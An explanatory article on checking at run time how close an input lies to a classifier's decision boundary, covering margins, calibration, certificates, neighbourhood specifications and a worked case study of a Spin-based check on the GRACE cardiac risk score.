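# Checking at run time how close an input lies to a classifier's decision boundary, and using the check in ensembles

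## What does it mean for an input to lie close to a decision boundary?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam or not spam. It normally returns an answer for every input, even one unlike anything in its training data. An input lies close to the classifier's decision boundary if a small change to the input would change the predicted class. A boundary check is a second program that runs beside the classifier and tests each input for this as it arrives. If the input is close to the boundary, the user has a reason to treat the prediction as less certain. In an ensemble, a group of classifiers that share one task, the check also gives a reason to prefer one member's answer to another's on a given input.

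### Scores, boundary and distance

Most classifiers compute a number for each class, called the class score, and predict the class with the highest score. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns one score per class. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second-highest. A margin of zero means that two classes tie for first place.

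*Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) defines the decision boundary between two classes as the set of inputs on which their scores are equal. With more than two classes, only the inputs where the two tie for the highest score matter, since a tie for third place does not affect the prediction. The decision boundary of the whole classifier is the set of inputs at which its predicted class changes. This boundary is typically a curve if the input consists of two numbers, and a surface in a 150,000-dimensional space if the input is an image of 150,000 pixel values.

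The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to an input that changes its predicted class. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it as a minimisation:

distance(x) = the minimum of ‖r‖ over all r for which class(x + r) ≠ class(x)

Here x is the input, r is a list of changes with one entry for each number in x, and ‖r‖ is the ordinary geometric length of r. (Strictly, the smallest such r only reaches the boundary, and crossing it takes a slightly larger change.) Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated this distance for several image classifiers of the time and divided it by the length of the image, measured the same way. The average was 0.2 for LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, and 0.0019 for GoogLeNet, a much larger network that classifies photographs. For GoogLeNet, a change about a fifth of one per cent as large as the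 photograph was therefore enough on average. Their algorithm may miss the smallest change, so the true distances could be shorter.

### A linear example

A single formula gives the distance in the simplest case, a linear classifier with two classes and an input of two numbers. The classifier computes one score, f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a pair of weights, b is an offset and w·x is the sum of the products of matching entries. It predicts the first class if the score is positive and the second if it is negative, so the boundary is the straight line on which f(x) = 0. If the second class has a fixed score of zero, the margin equals the absolute value of f(x).

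A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −10 gives an input x the score f(x) = w · x + b, and its decision boundary is the line where f(x) = 0. The input x = (3, 4) has a score of 9 + 16 − 10 = 15. Its distance from the line is |f(x)| / ‖w‖, a formula that *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states as a lemma, together with the smallest change to x that reaches the line. Here ‖w‖ = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance is 15/5 = 3. The smallest change is (−1.8, −2.4), which is perpendicular to the line and moves x to (1.2, 1.6), where the score is zero.

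Many classifiers convert their scores to probabilities. For two classes, the usual conversion is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which turns a score of 15 into a probability of about 0.9999997. Multiplying w and b by 0.1 lowers the score to 1.5 and the probability to about 0.82. The line where the score is zero doesn't move, because a tenth of zero is still zero, and the input's distance from it is still 1.5/0.5 = 3.

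| | w | b | Score of x | Probability | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 4) | −10 | 15 | 0.9999997 | 3 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | (0.3, 0.4) | −1 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 3 |

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) treats the general case, in which all of a classifier's scores are multiplied by the same positive constant. This preserves the order of the scores, so every predicted class stays the same, but the probabilities move towards equality as the constant shrinks and towards certainty as it grows. By choosing the constant, an engineer could give the input above any probability between 0.5 and 1 and leave its distance at 3. Converting between a reported probability and a distance to the boundary therefore requires further information, in this case the length of w.

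Within a single linear classifier of two classes, all inputs share the same w, so sorting them by probability of the predicted class gives the same order as sorting them by distance. The two orders can differ across different classifiers, when the boundary is curved, or when there are more than two classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues show that in a linear classifier with many classes, the distance to the boundary with each other class is the gap in scores divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. Suppose the runner-up trails the predicted class by 2 points with a weight difference of length 1, and the third class trails by 4 points with a weight difference of length 4. The boundary with the runner-up is then 2 units away and the boundary with the third class only 1, so the third class has the nearer boundary even though the runner-up has the smaller gap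 in scores.

Distance also depends on how one measures the size of a change to x, so a statement that an input is "close" to the boundary is incomplete without the measure used. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the distance formula for a family of measures. If size means the largest absolute change to any single entry of x, the distance in the example is 15/(3 + 4) = 15/7, or about 2.14. If it means the sum of the absolute changes to all entries, the distance is 15/4 = 3.75.

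### Calibration, and why a probability may mislead

The length of w depends heavily on how long training lasted. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyzes linear classifiers whose training examples a flat boundary can separate perfectly. The classifiers are trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts weights step by step to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The loss never reaches a minimum in this case, because larger weights always lower it a little more. The paper proves that the length of w grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction settles on the separator that stays farthest from the nearest training examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) restates the result in its theory of deep learning. Late in training, therefore, the probabilities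 keep climbing while the boundary barely moves. Under logarithmic growth, an input with a score of 1.5 after a thousand steps would have a score near 3 after a million, and its probability would rise from 0.82 to 0.95. The proof covers linear classifiers and only a restricted case of deep networks, so the evidence for deep networks in general has to come from experiment.

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports on a 110-layer network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. The average probability the network assigned to its predicted class, called its confidence, was well above its accuracy. The paper's explanation resembles the one for the linear case. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising confidence. During one stretch of training, the network's error on new images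 fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities on those images got worse.

The standard for judging such probabilities is calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the inputs to which it gives a class a probability of 0.8 belong to that class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of nearly 2,000 experiments, reports that modern classifiers are often poorly calibrated. The usual remedy is to leave the classifier unchanged and fit a correction to its probabilities on separate labelled examples. One popular correction, temperature scaling, fits a single number and multiplies all the scores by it, which is the operation in the table above. This can improve the probabilities, but it doesn't change any input's distance from the decision boundary.

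Even perfect calibration only describes groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that knowing that 70% of the predictions with confidence 0.7 are correct does not identify the 30% that will fail. For example, if 70% of a clinic's patients have a disease, a classifier that ignores its input and gives every patient a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell one patient from another. To make a decision about one patient, the clinic needs information that varies usefully with the input. Distance to the decision boundary may provide this if errors cluster at short distances, which has to be measured.

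### Before deployment and during use

Engineers can examine a classifier at design time, before anyone relies on it, or at run time, while it is working. Huang and colleagues model design-time examination on aviation and car manufacture, where a maker has to show an authority that a product behaves correctly before selling it. Full design-time verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range.

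A classifier is locally robust at an input if it gives the same class to every point in the input's neighbourhood, which is the set of altered versions that a check covers. No useful classifier is locally robust everywhere, because any classifier that assigns at least two classes over a continuous range of inputs has a decision boundary, and local robustness fails at the inputs right beside it. At design time, one can therefore only establish local robustness for particular regions or measure how often it holds on a sample. Neither method shows whether the classifier is locally robust at a new input outside the regions examined.

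A run-time check examines a single input while the classifier is in use, when nobody yet knows the right answer. Huang and colleagues want this general kind of monitoring because a training set cannot cover a space with so many dimensions, and a network may go wrong on inputs that have no training example nearby. The check takes time, and it has to finish before the prediction is due.

When an input fails the boundary check, the system can show the prediction with a warning, abstain, or pass the input to a fallback classifier. Abstaining means withholding the prediction, usually so that a person or another system decides. Guo and colleagues describe similar handovers for low confidence. A self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors when its camera network has low confidence about an obstacle, and a diagnostic network with low confidence should hand control to a doctor. A failed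 boundary check could trigger the same steps. Each response has drawbacks. A system that abstains on half its inputs leaves half the decisions to someone or something else, and a fallback classifier helps only if it does better than the first one on the inputs it receives.

### Certificates and counterexamples

A boundary check can produce two kinds of firm result. One is a counterexample, a point in the neighbourhood that receives a different class. The boundary can be no farther from the input than this point, so a counterexample gives an upper bound on the distance. The other is a certificate, a proof for one particular input that its neighbourhood contains no counterexample. A certificate for all changes up to a given size gives a lower bound on the distance, called the certified radius. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) derives such lower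 bounds for a common type of neural network.

In the linear example, let the neighbourhood be a disc around x = (3, 4). If the radius is 2, a certificate exists because the boundary is 3 away. If the radius is 4, there are counterexamples, such as (1, 1), which is about 3.6 from x and has a score of 3 + 4 − 10 = −3.

A check is sound if it never issues a certificate when a counterexample exists. Suppose a check draws ten points at random from the disc of radius 4 and issues a certificate if all ten receive the same class as x. Only about 7% of the disc's area lies beyond the line, so all ten points miss that part nearly half the time. The check is unsound because it then issues a certificate even though the disc contains counterexamples.

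A check is complete if it issues a certificate whenever no counterexample exists. Many fast methods are incomplete because they replace the true set of possibilities with a larger one that is easier to handle. Huang and colleagues note that such over-approximation keeps soundness but not completeness. In the linear example, such a method might enclose a disc of radius 2.5 in a square and find the lowest score in the square. That score is 1.5 + 6 − 10 = −2.5, at the corner (0.5, 1.5), which lies outside the disc. The check therefore cannot issue a certificate, even though the whole disc lies on one side of the line. This method can issue certificates only up to a radius of 15/7, although the true distance is 3.

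An unsound check accepts some fragile predictions as stable. A sound but incomplete check sends some stable predictions to the doctor or the fallback classifier unnecessarily, and if this happens often, people may start to ignore the check.

A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. The survey by Huang and colleagues formally defines local robustness by comparing the classifier's outputs only with one another, but defines an error by comparing the output with a human judgement. A classifier that labels every scan benign would be certified on every scan, at any radius, and would miss every tumour. A failed check does not prove a mistake either, because an input can lie next to the boundary and still be on the correct side of it.

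An input can even lie far from the boundary where the classifier has the least training data. In the linear example, the input (300, 400) has a score of 2,490 and lies 498 units from the boundary, whether or not any training examples are near it. Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, therefore distinguish inputs whose nearby training examples belong to conflicting classes, which their method labels "I may know", from inputs with no training examples nearby, which it labels "I don't know". A boundary check is suited to the first kind of input but can miss the second.

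A classifier may also fail to learn a boundary that exists in the world. *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level* (Inoue, 2019) sketches a small region of one class that the trained classifier assigns to another, giving inputs there a high probability of belonging to the wrong class. Some errors Inoue found fit this explanation. One GoogLeNet misclassified 43 of the 5,000 photographs on which it was most confident, and a second, independently trained GoogLeNet made the same mistake on all 43. Inoue sorted the photographs by probability and did not measure distances, so the 43 may not all lie far from a boundary. But an input deep inside a misclassified region would pass a boundary check, and a sound and complete check would correctly certify that the input is far from the classifier's boundary.

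## How is the neighbourhood of an input specified?

A boundary check needs an exact definition of "small change" before it can run. Write F(x) for the class that the classifier predicts for an input x, and N(x) for the neighbourhood of x. The classifier is locally robust at x if

F(x') = F(x) for every x' in N(x).

A program can test this property without knowing the correct class. *Robustness Margin*, by Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, measures robustness before deployment and uses a narrower definition that covers only inputs the classifier gets right. A run-time check cannot use this definition because the correct class is unknown.

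The rest of the specification is the choice of N(x), and one input can pass with one neighbourhood and fail with another.

### One radius for every feature

The usual choice, according to *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023), is a ball, which contains every point within a radius ε of x. Three measures of size are common, and each gives a ball of a different shape:

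- L∞: the largest |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| is at most ε
- L2: √(Σ(x'ᵢ − xᵢ)²) is at most ε
- L1: Σ|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| is at most ε

In the linear example above, the input (3, 4) lies 2.14 from the boundary in L∞, 3 in L2 and 3.75 in L1. With ε = 2.5, only the L∞ ball contains counterexamples. The gap between the measures widens as the number of input dimensions grows. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, an L∞ radius of 0.03 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.03 at once, a change of 0.84 in L2 and about 23.5 in L1.

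A single radius makes sense for pixels because they all share one scale, commonly 0 to 255, as *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) points out. The columns of a table usually don't. Take an invented classifier that computes a patient's risk score from age in years, creatinine (a blood value that reflects kidney function, here in mg/dL) and diabetes (1 for yes, 0 for no):

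f = 0.05 × age + creatinine + 0.8 × diabetes − 5

The classifier predicts high risk if f is positive. A patient of 70 with a creatinine of 1.0 and no diabetes has a score of 3.5 + 1.0 − 5 = −0.5, so the prediction is low risk. With diabetes held fixed for now, an L∞ ball of radius 1 lets age vary by a year, which is modest, but it lets creatinine vary from 0 to 2.0. At 2.0 the score is +0.5 and the patient fails the check, although a laboratory would rarely be wrong by that much. A radius of 0.1 suits creatinine better, but it lets age vary by only about five weeks. The result also depends on the units. In µmol/L the same creatinine value is about 88, so a radius of 1 allows an error of only about 1%.

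*Not All Datasets Are Born Equal* (2020) criticises the L2 measure for this reason. *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models* (2022) proposes measuring change in percentiles instead, by sorting each feature's values in the training data and letting ε control movement along the sorted list. With ε at five percentile points, a patient at the 60th percentile for age could move to any age between the 55th and the 65th. This removes the dependence on units, but percentiles describe how much patients differ from one another, not how far a measurement may be off. Where few patients have similar values, five percentile points can cover a very large change.

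Categories cause a different problem. Programs often store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, so that three possible values become (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) notes that switching from one category to another always produces the same large L2 distance, which is √2, or about 1.41. A ball with a smaller radius never includes the switch, but it does include points such as (0.1, 0.9, 0), which correspond to no category. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026) applied a search method designed for images to 1,000 records of network traffic. The altered records contained values as high as 247,739 in a feature whose entries should sum to 1 for each record, and a counterexample with such values is not evidence about any record the classifier could receive.

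*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (2022) raises the question of whether a change of device from Android to iPhone counts as imperceptible, and suggests measuring a change by its cost to an attacker. For a check that guards against recording errors, the likelihood of the error seems a better measure than the cost of an attack. There is no agreed measure, since *TabularBench* (2024) reports that researchers have not compared the proposed alternatives with one another or with human judgement.

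### A separate range for each feature

A box gives each feature its own lower and upper limit:

N(x) = all x' with aᵢ ≤ x'ᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i

*Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) specifies a neighbourhood by limits written in VNN-LIB, a language for stating properties of neural networks. These limits go to Marabou, a program that returns a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

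For the patient above, suppose age may be off by 1 year and creatinine by 0.2. The largest possible rise in the score is 0.05 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.25, so the score stays at or below −0.25 and the patient gets a certificate. The limits can be asymmetrical. If the form asks for age at the last birthday, a recorded 70 means a true age anywhere from 70 up to 71.

Some boxes contain impossible inputs. *Investigating Imperceptibility* gives the example of a person whose altered age is 200 years. Trimming the limits to feasible values prevents this, but it doesn't help when features depend on one another. A box that lets height, weight and body mass index vary separately includes patients whose index contradicts their height and weight, and a counterexample there could trigger a needless warning.

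Categorical features are usually held fixed. In *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) define the distance between two values of a categorical feature as 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ, and give every feature its own tolerance. A tolerance of 0.5 then holds a categorical feature fixed, and a tolerance of 1 lets it take any value.

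Holding a category fixed assumes that it was recorded correctly. If the patient above has undiagnosed diabetes, the correct entry is 1 and the score rises from −0.5 to +0.3, which is high risk. The certificate for the original box is still valid, because it covers only patients without diabetes, but it doesn't apply to this patient. Nothing in its output would alert the doctor to this.

The check can cover such errors by testing additional boxes, one for each alternative entry. With ten yes/no features, allowing for at most one wrong entry takes 11 boxes, and allowing for any combination of wrong entries takes 1,024. The additional boxes also produce more warnings. In the example, if the diabetes entry may be wrong, the check flags every non-diabetic patient with a score between −0.8 and 0, even if age and creatinine are exact. A compromise is to include only the alternatives that people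 confuse, such as "never smoked" and "former smoker". *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data* makes a similar point about attackers, who can change some categories more easily than others.

### Rotation, lighting and other natural changes

A camera may tilt, or the light may change. A small tilt can turn a pixel at the edge of a letter from black to white, so an L∞ ball wide enough to include the tilted image would include almost every other image too. A better specification describes the change itself:

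N(x) = all T(x, θ) with θ in a stated range

Here T is a transformation and θ sets its strength. For a rotation, θ is an angle. A program computes the new value at a position (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, by looking up the old image at (u cos θ + v sin θ, −u sin θ + v cos θ). For the position (10, 0) and an angle of 10 degrees, this is (9.85, −1.74), which falls between pixels, so the program averages the nearest ones. A change of lighting can be written as (1 + c) × value + b, limited to the range 0 to 1, where c changes the contrast and b the brightness. With c = 0.2 and b = 0.1, a pixel of 0.5 becomes 0.7.

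*Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2023) combines a rotation, shift or change of scale with a change of lighting. Its classifiers are tree ensembles, which add or average the outputs of many decision trees, each of which compares single features with fixed thresholds. The verification program accepts boxes, so the paper has to turn each combined change into a range of values for each pixel. In its worked example, a pixel starts at 5 and takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 as the image rotates in five steps. The range is therefore 1 to 6, and a lighting change of up to 1 in either direction widens it to 0 to 7.

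The resulting box allows each pixel to take any value in its range regardless of the others, so it contains many images that no rotation could produce. It may also miss an extreme pixel value between two sampled angles, though this error is small if the angles are closely spaced. The experiment on handwritten digits used 1,001 angles between 0 and 10 degrees.

The results were poor even though the training data included rotated digits. The largest gradient-boosted ensemble, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, classified 91.61% of 10,000 test images correctly but was locally robust on only 20.21%. The images that failed the check included all of its errors, as well as correctly classified images that made up 71.40% of the test set. A person reviewing every failure would see about 80% of the images, and about one in ten of those would be an error. Some of the failures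 may come from images in the box that aren't rotations, which would make the classifier look more fragile than it is.

### Tolerating some changes of class

A satellite image may show a road running through a field, so that both "highway" and "annual crop" describe it fairly. Local robustness treats a switch between these two classes as seriously as a switch to "sea". Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, let the classifier return a set of classes instead. Write Fᵏ(x) for the k classes with the highest scores. The relaxed property holds if, for some k up to a chosen limit K,

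Fᵏ(x') = Fᵏ(x) for every x' in N(x).

Suppose the scores are 5.0 for highway, 4.9 for annual crop and 1.0 for forest, and no change in the neighbourhood can move any score by more than 0.5. The first two classes can swap places, but forest cannot overtake either, so the pair {highway, annual crop} is stable. A larger k doesn't always make the top-k set more stable. If highway were far ahead and the next two classes nearly tied, the top class would be stable but the top pair would not. Earlier work instead required the true class to stay among the top k, which a run-time check can't test.

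A stricter version, affinity robustness, accepts a stable set only if it belongs to a list of permitted groups. Leino and Fredrikson tested both versions on EuroSAT, a set of small satellite images in ten classes. Under ordinary local robustness, the check rejected 20.4% of the images. It rejected 7.3% when it could return up to three classes, and 17.0% when the only added option was to group highways and rivers with another class. They trained a separate network for each property, so the lower rejection rates reflect both the looser test and the different training. Users also get a less specific answer. If a classifier has only two classes, returning both is always "stable" but gives the user no information.

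Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, studied how often checks of strict local robustness report a violation when an expert would accept the change of class. They call such a counterexample a false positive. In one of their examples, the program alters a handwritten 0 until the network classifies it as a 6, but the altered image does look like a 6.

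The study used a verification program called α,β-CROWN to test three networks for handwritten digits and three for small photographs, on 1,000 images drawn at random from each collection. The radius was 0.03 for photographs and either 0.03 or 0.05 for digits. There were too many counterexamples for people to judge, so an ensemble stood in for the expert. It accepted a class if at least three of its nine networks for digits, or four of its 13 for photographs, voted for that class. If no class got enough votes, the threshold was lowered. A counterexample counted as false if the tested network's answer was among the accepted classes.

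The published rates of false violations are 6.9% for digits and 1.95% for photographs, but these come from a single network in each case. Over all networks and radii, the counts are 190 of 3,320 (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 (3.4%). The researchers also inspected the counterexamples for those two single networks by hand:

| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False according to the ensemble | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
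| False according to people | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| False according to both | 35 | 8 |

The paper reports 12.86% for the human verdict on digits, which doesn't match its own counts. More importantly, the ensemble was a weak substitute for an expert because it missed more than half of the false violations that people found.

Afzal and colleagues then changed the property to allow the network any answer that the ensemble accepts for the original image. People judged 22 of the 682 remaining counterexamples (3.2%) to be false, but the number of certificates for that network rose only from 294 to 307. They conclude that ordinary local robustness is too conservative, but on these counts about nine in ten of the violations it found were genuine. Even a false violation may be useful at run time, because a person might reasonably want to see a 0 that needs only a slight change to look like a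 6.

### Conditions on confidence

Local robustness always fails right beside a decision boundary, so Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues require it only where the classifier is confident. If the confidence at x is above a threshold κ, every x' in N(x) must receive the same class as x.

They tested a small network that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. They found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7, and obtained proofs for thresholds above 0.75, even with large tolerances. These proofs cover every pair of nearby inputs. A bank with such a proof would need to run the same check only on applicants who don't exceed the threshold.

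Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, found the 2024 property too strict for some networks that seem safe. Suppose the threshold is 0.9, an input has a confidence of 0.95, and a nearby point receives another class with a confidence of 0.55. This point violates the 2024 property but not the 2026 version, which fails only if both predictions are above the threshold. The paper's rationale is that a system may already send low-confidence predictions to a person. This only partly justifies the change for a run-time check, because the person would see the input only if it arrived as the low-confidence version. The confident version would go through, although a small recording error might be the only difference between them.

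Both properties also depend on the confidence number, which an engineer can lower by rescaling the scores. If rescaling leaves no input with confidence above the threshold κ, the property holds even though the classifier has not improved. A proof is therefore more useful when confidence exceeds κ on a large share of real inputs.

### Bounding the share of counterexamples

A probabilistic version of local robustness allows a small share of the neighbourhood to change class:

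P(F(x') ≠ F(x)) ≤ δ, for x' drawn at random from N(x)

In the linear example, about 7% of the disc of radius 4 around (3, 4) lies beyond the boundary. If all points in the disc are equally likely, the input passes with δ = 0.1 and fails with δ = 0.05. It would pass more easily if small changes were more likely than large ones, so the specification has to include a distribution as well as a neighbourhood.

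Zhong, Tian and Ray (2020), in *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations*, define an image's neighbours as the versions produced by rotating it by up to 30 degrees and shifting it by up to 3 pixels. Neighbour accuracy is the share of these versions, including the original, that the network classifies correctly. They call an image weak if its neighbour accuracy is below a cut-off. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 42% of the test images were weak at a cut-off of 0.75 and 20% at 0.50.

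Neighbour accuracy requires the true class, which is unknown at run time, so the run-time check measures agreement among the predictions instead. It squares the share of the image's altered versions assigned to each class and adds up the squares. If two of five versions go to one class and three to another, the result is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and full agreement gives 1. With 15 altered versions per image, this number tracked neighbour accuracy closely.

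Fifteen samples are fast to test but support only a weak guarantee. If all 15 receive the same class as x, we can be 95% confident only that less than about 18% of the neighbourhood is classified differently, because 0.82 to the power of 15 is about 0.05. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 samples, all with the same class as x. Even then, some points in the neighbourhood may be classified differently, and an attacker may find them by searching deliberately rather than sampling at random.

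### Setting the ranges

If the check is meant to guard against measurement error, it is natural to base the ranges on how much repeated measurements vary. A laboratory can find this out by testing the same blood sample several times. The ranges also have to allow for the number of features. If each of eight ranges contains the true value 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all eight true values lie inside the box only about 66% of the time. To reach 95% for the whole box, each range has to contain its true value about 99.4% of the time.

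Where no such data exist, somebody has to judge how wide the neighbourhood should be. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani warn that a large range of rotation or scale includes images that no longer resemble their label, and they want a domain expert involved. A 6 rotated far enough becomes a 9, and the classifier should then change its answer.

Kielhöfer and colleagues try to rely less on experts by starting from an acceptable failure rate. They measure the distance to the boundary for many correctly classified inputs and choose the radius so that only a small share of them, such as 5%, lie closer to the boundary than that. The radius is 0.44 in their illustration. If a run-time check uses this radius, the chosen rate fixes the share of correct predictions that trigger a warning. But the radius depends on the classifier, not on how accurately the inputs were measured. A fragile classifier gets a small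 radius, so it produces no more warnings on correct predictions than a robust one, even if ordinary measurement errors often change its answers.

Widening a range never reduces the number of flagged inputs, since every counterexample in the smaller neighbourhood is also in the larger one. For one digit network in the study by Afzal and colleagues, raising the radius from 0.03 to 0.05 reduced the number of certified images from 294 to 96 out of 993. Narrow ranges leave out real errors in the data, and wide ones may flag so many inputs that the warnings stop being useful.

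The neighbourhood's settings can be chosen by trying many on labelled data and keeping the one whose warnings best match the classifier's errors, provided the final evaluation uses different data. If it uses the same data, luck inflates the result. For example, suppose 20 useless checks each flag any input at random with probability one half, and the data set has 10 errors. Any one check has about a 5% chance of catching at least 8 of the errors, but the chance that the best of the 20 does so is about two in three. On new inputs, that check would catch only about half the errors, and it would flag about half of all inputs. Real settings overlap, so the effect is usually smaller than with independent random checks, but it doesn't disappear.

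## What happened when the check was tried on a cardiac risk score?

In 2020, researchers at the University of Coimbra in Portugal applied a boundary check to the records of 460 heart patients. The neighbourhood around each record is a box in which four measurements may vary and every categorical feature keeps its recorded value. *Online Verification through Model Checking of Medical Critical Intelligent Systems* (Martins, Barbosa and colleagues, 2020), a short workshop paper, describes the check and its results. Martins's master's dissertation, *Verifiable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), gives more of the program and adds an experiment in which a second classifier decides whenever the check fails.

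### The GRACE score and its threshold

The classifier uses the GRACE score, which takes its name from the Global Registry of Acute Coronary Events. Doctors use the score for patients with acute coronary syndrome, a sudden reduction in the blood supply to the heart. *Risk Scores for Patients with Chest Pain* describes how the investigators derived it from a registry of 11,389 patients. They identified eight factors that predict death:

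- age
- heart rate
- systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual readings)
- creatinine
- Killip class, a four-step scale of heart failure
- cardiac arrest at admission
- a shift in one segment of the electrocardiogram, called the ST segment
- raised cardiac enzymes

Each factor adds points, and the total can range from 1 to 372. *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease* reports a C-statistic of 0.83 for the score in predicting deaths in hospital. This means a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher total than a randomly chosen survivor about 83% of the time.

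GRACE's developers did not divide patients into risk categories, but the Coimbra program classifies a total of 145 or more as high risk and anything lower as low risk. The decision boundary is therefore where the total crosses 145, and a different threshold would move it.

The 460 patients came to Santa Cruz Hospital, near Lisbon, between March 1999 and July 2001. Thirty-three of them (7.2%) died or had a heart attack within 30 days. Martins lists GRACE as a six-month score, so the study tests it over a shorter period than it was built for.

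### How the program searches the neighbourhood

The check relies on Spin, a model checker. A model checker explores every state that a program can reach and tests whether a stated property holds there. Spin reads programs written in a language called Promela, so Martins translated the GRACE program from Python into Promela by hand. The check then takes four steps for each patient:

1. The Python program computes the patient's class from the recorded values.
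2. The recorded values and the class enter the Promela program as constants.
3. For each of the four measurements, a command called "select" lets Spin choose any value in a range around the recorded one. The ranges are ±4 years for age, ±5 beats per minute for heart rate, ±3 mmHg for systolic pressure and ±0.1 mg/dL for creatinine.
4. The Promela program adds up the points for the chosen values, compares the total with 145, and asserts that the resulting class equals the recorded patient's class.

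Spin checks every combination of choices. If the assertion fails for any combination, that combination is a counterexample, and the program labels the prediction "not confident". If the assertion never fails, the program labels the prediction "confident", which amounts to a certificate for that patient's box.

Take a patient aged 48 whose other factors add 118 points. In the published listing, an age from 40 to 49 adds 15 points and an age from 50 to 59 adds 29. The patient's total is 118 + 15 = 133, which is low risk. The range for age runs from 44 to 52. At 50, the total becomes 118 + 29 = 147, which is high risk, so the assertion fails and the patient is "not confident". (The listings use ranges of ±3 and ±5 years where the experiment used ±4, but all three include the age of 50.)

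The example also shows that a patient closer to the high-risk threshold can get a certificate when one further away doesn't, because points change only at the edges between bands, such as the one between 49 and 50. With ten-year bands and a range of ±4, only a patient whose age ends in 4 or 5 is sure to stay in the same age band. Martins chose all four ranges to extend less than half a band on either side, so a patient in the middle of every band keeps the same total throughout the box. Such a patient can have 144 points, one short of high risk, and still get a certificate, while the 48-year-old, who is 12 points short, fails the check.

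The ranges also had to leave more than 75% of the patients in the confident group. Neither condition depends on measurement error, so the ranges may be wider or narrower than the real errors in a blood pressure reading or creatinine test.

Because Spin tries every combination of listed values, the check is sound and complete for those values, provided the Promela program matches the Python one. Martins ran a version with all ranges set to zero on the 460 patients, and Spin found none for whom the two programs gave different classes. This tests the translation on the recorded patients, but not on the altered ones that the boundary check generates.

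### A sum of extremes gives the same verdict

GRACE doesn't need a model checker for this purpose. Its total is a sum in which each term depends on one feature:

S(x) = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + s₈(x₈)

The features in a box vary independently, so the extreme totals can be added up feature by feature, as in the earlier example with age and creatinine:

highest total = the sum of the highest values of each sᵢ in its range

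lowest total = the sum of the lowest values of each sᵢ in its range

A low-risk prediction should get a certificate exactly when the highest total is below 145, and a high-risk prediction exactly when the lowest total is at least 145. This check is also sound and complete.

The table applies it to a second patient aged 48. The points for age come from the listing and the rest are invented.

| | Lowest in range | As recorded | Highest in range |
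|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 15 | 15 | 29 |
| Heart rate | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Systolic pressure | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Creatinine | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Categorical features | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Total | 121 | 125 | 145 |

Changing age alone raises the total to 139, and changing heart rate alone raises it to 131. Changing both raises it to 145, so the patient fails the check even though no single change is enough.

The sum also takes much less computation than a search through all combinations. If creatinine moves in steps of 0.1, the four ranges contain 9, 11, 7 and 3 values. The search must check 9 × 11 × 7 × 3 = 2,079 altered patients, while the sum needs the points for only 9 + 11 + 7 + 3 = 30 values. Spin stored 61,036 states for the average patient because it also records the program's intermediate steps.

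Even so, Spin took only 0.03 seconds per patient on average, and at most 0.05 seconds, on a laptop processor with about 132 megabytes of memory. These are execution times. The patient's values enter as constants before the program is compiled, so a hospital system would probably also need time to compile a new program for each patient.

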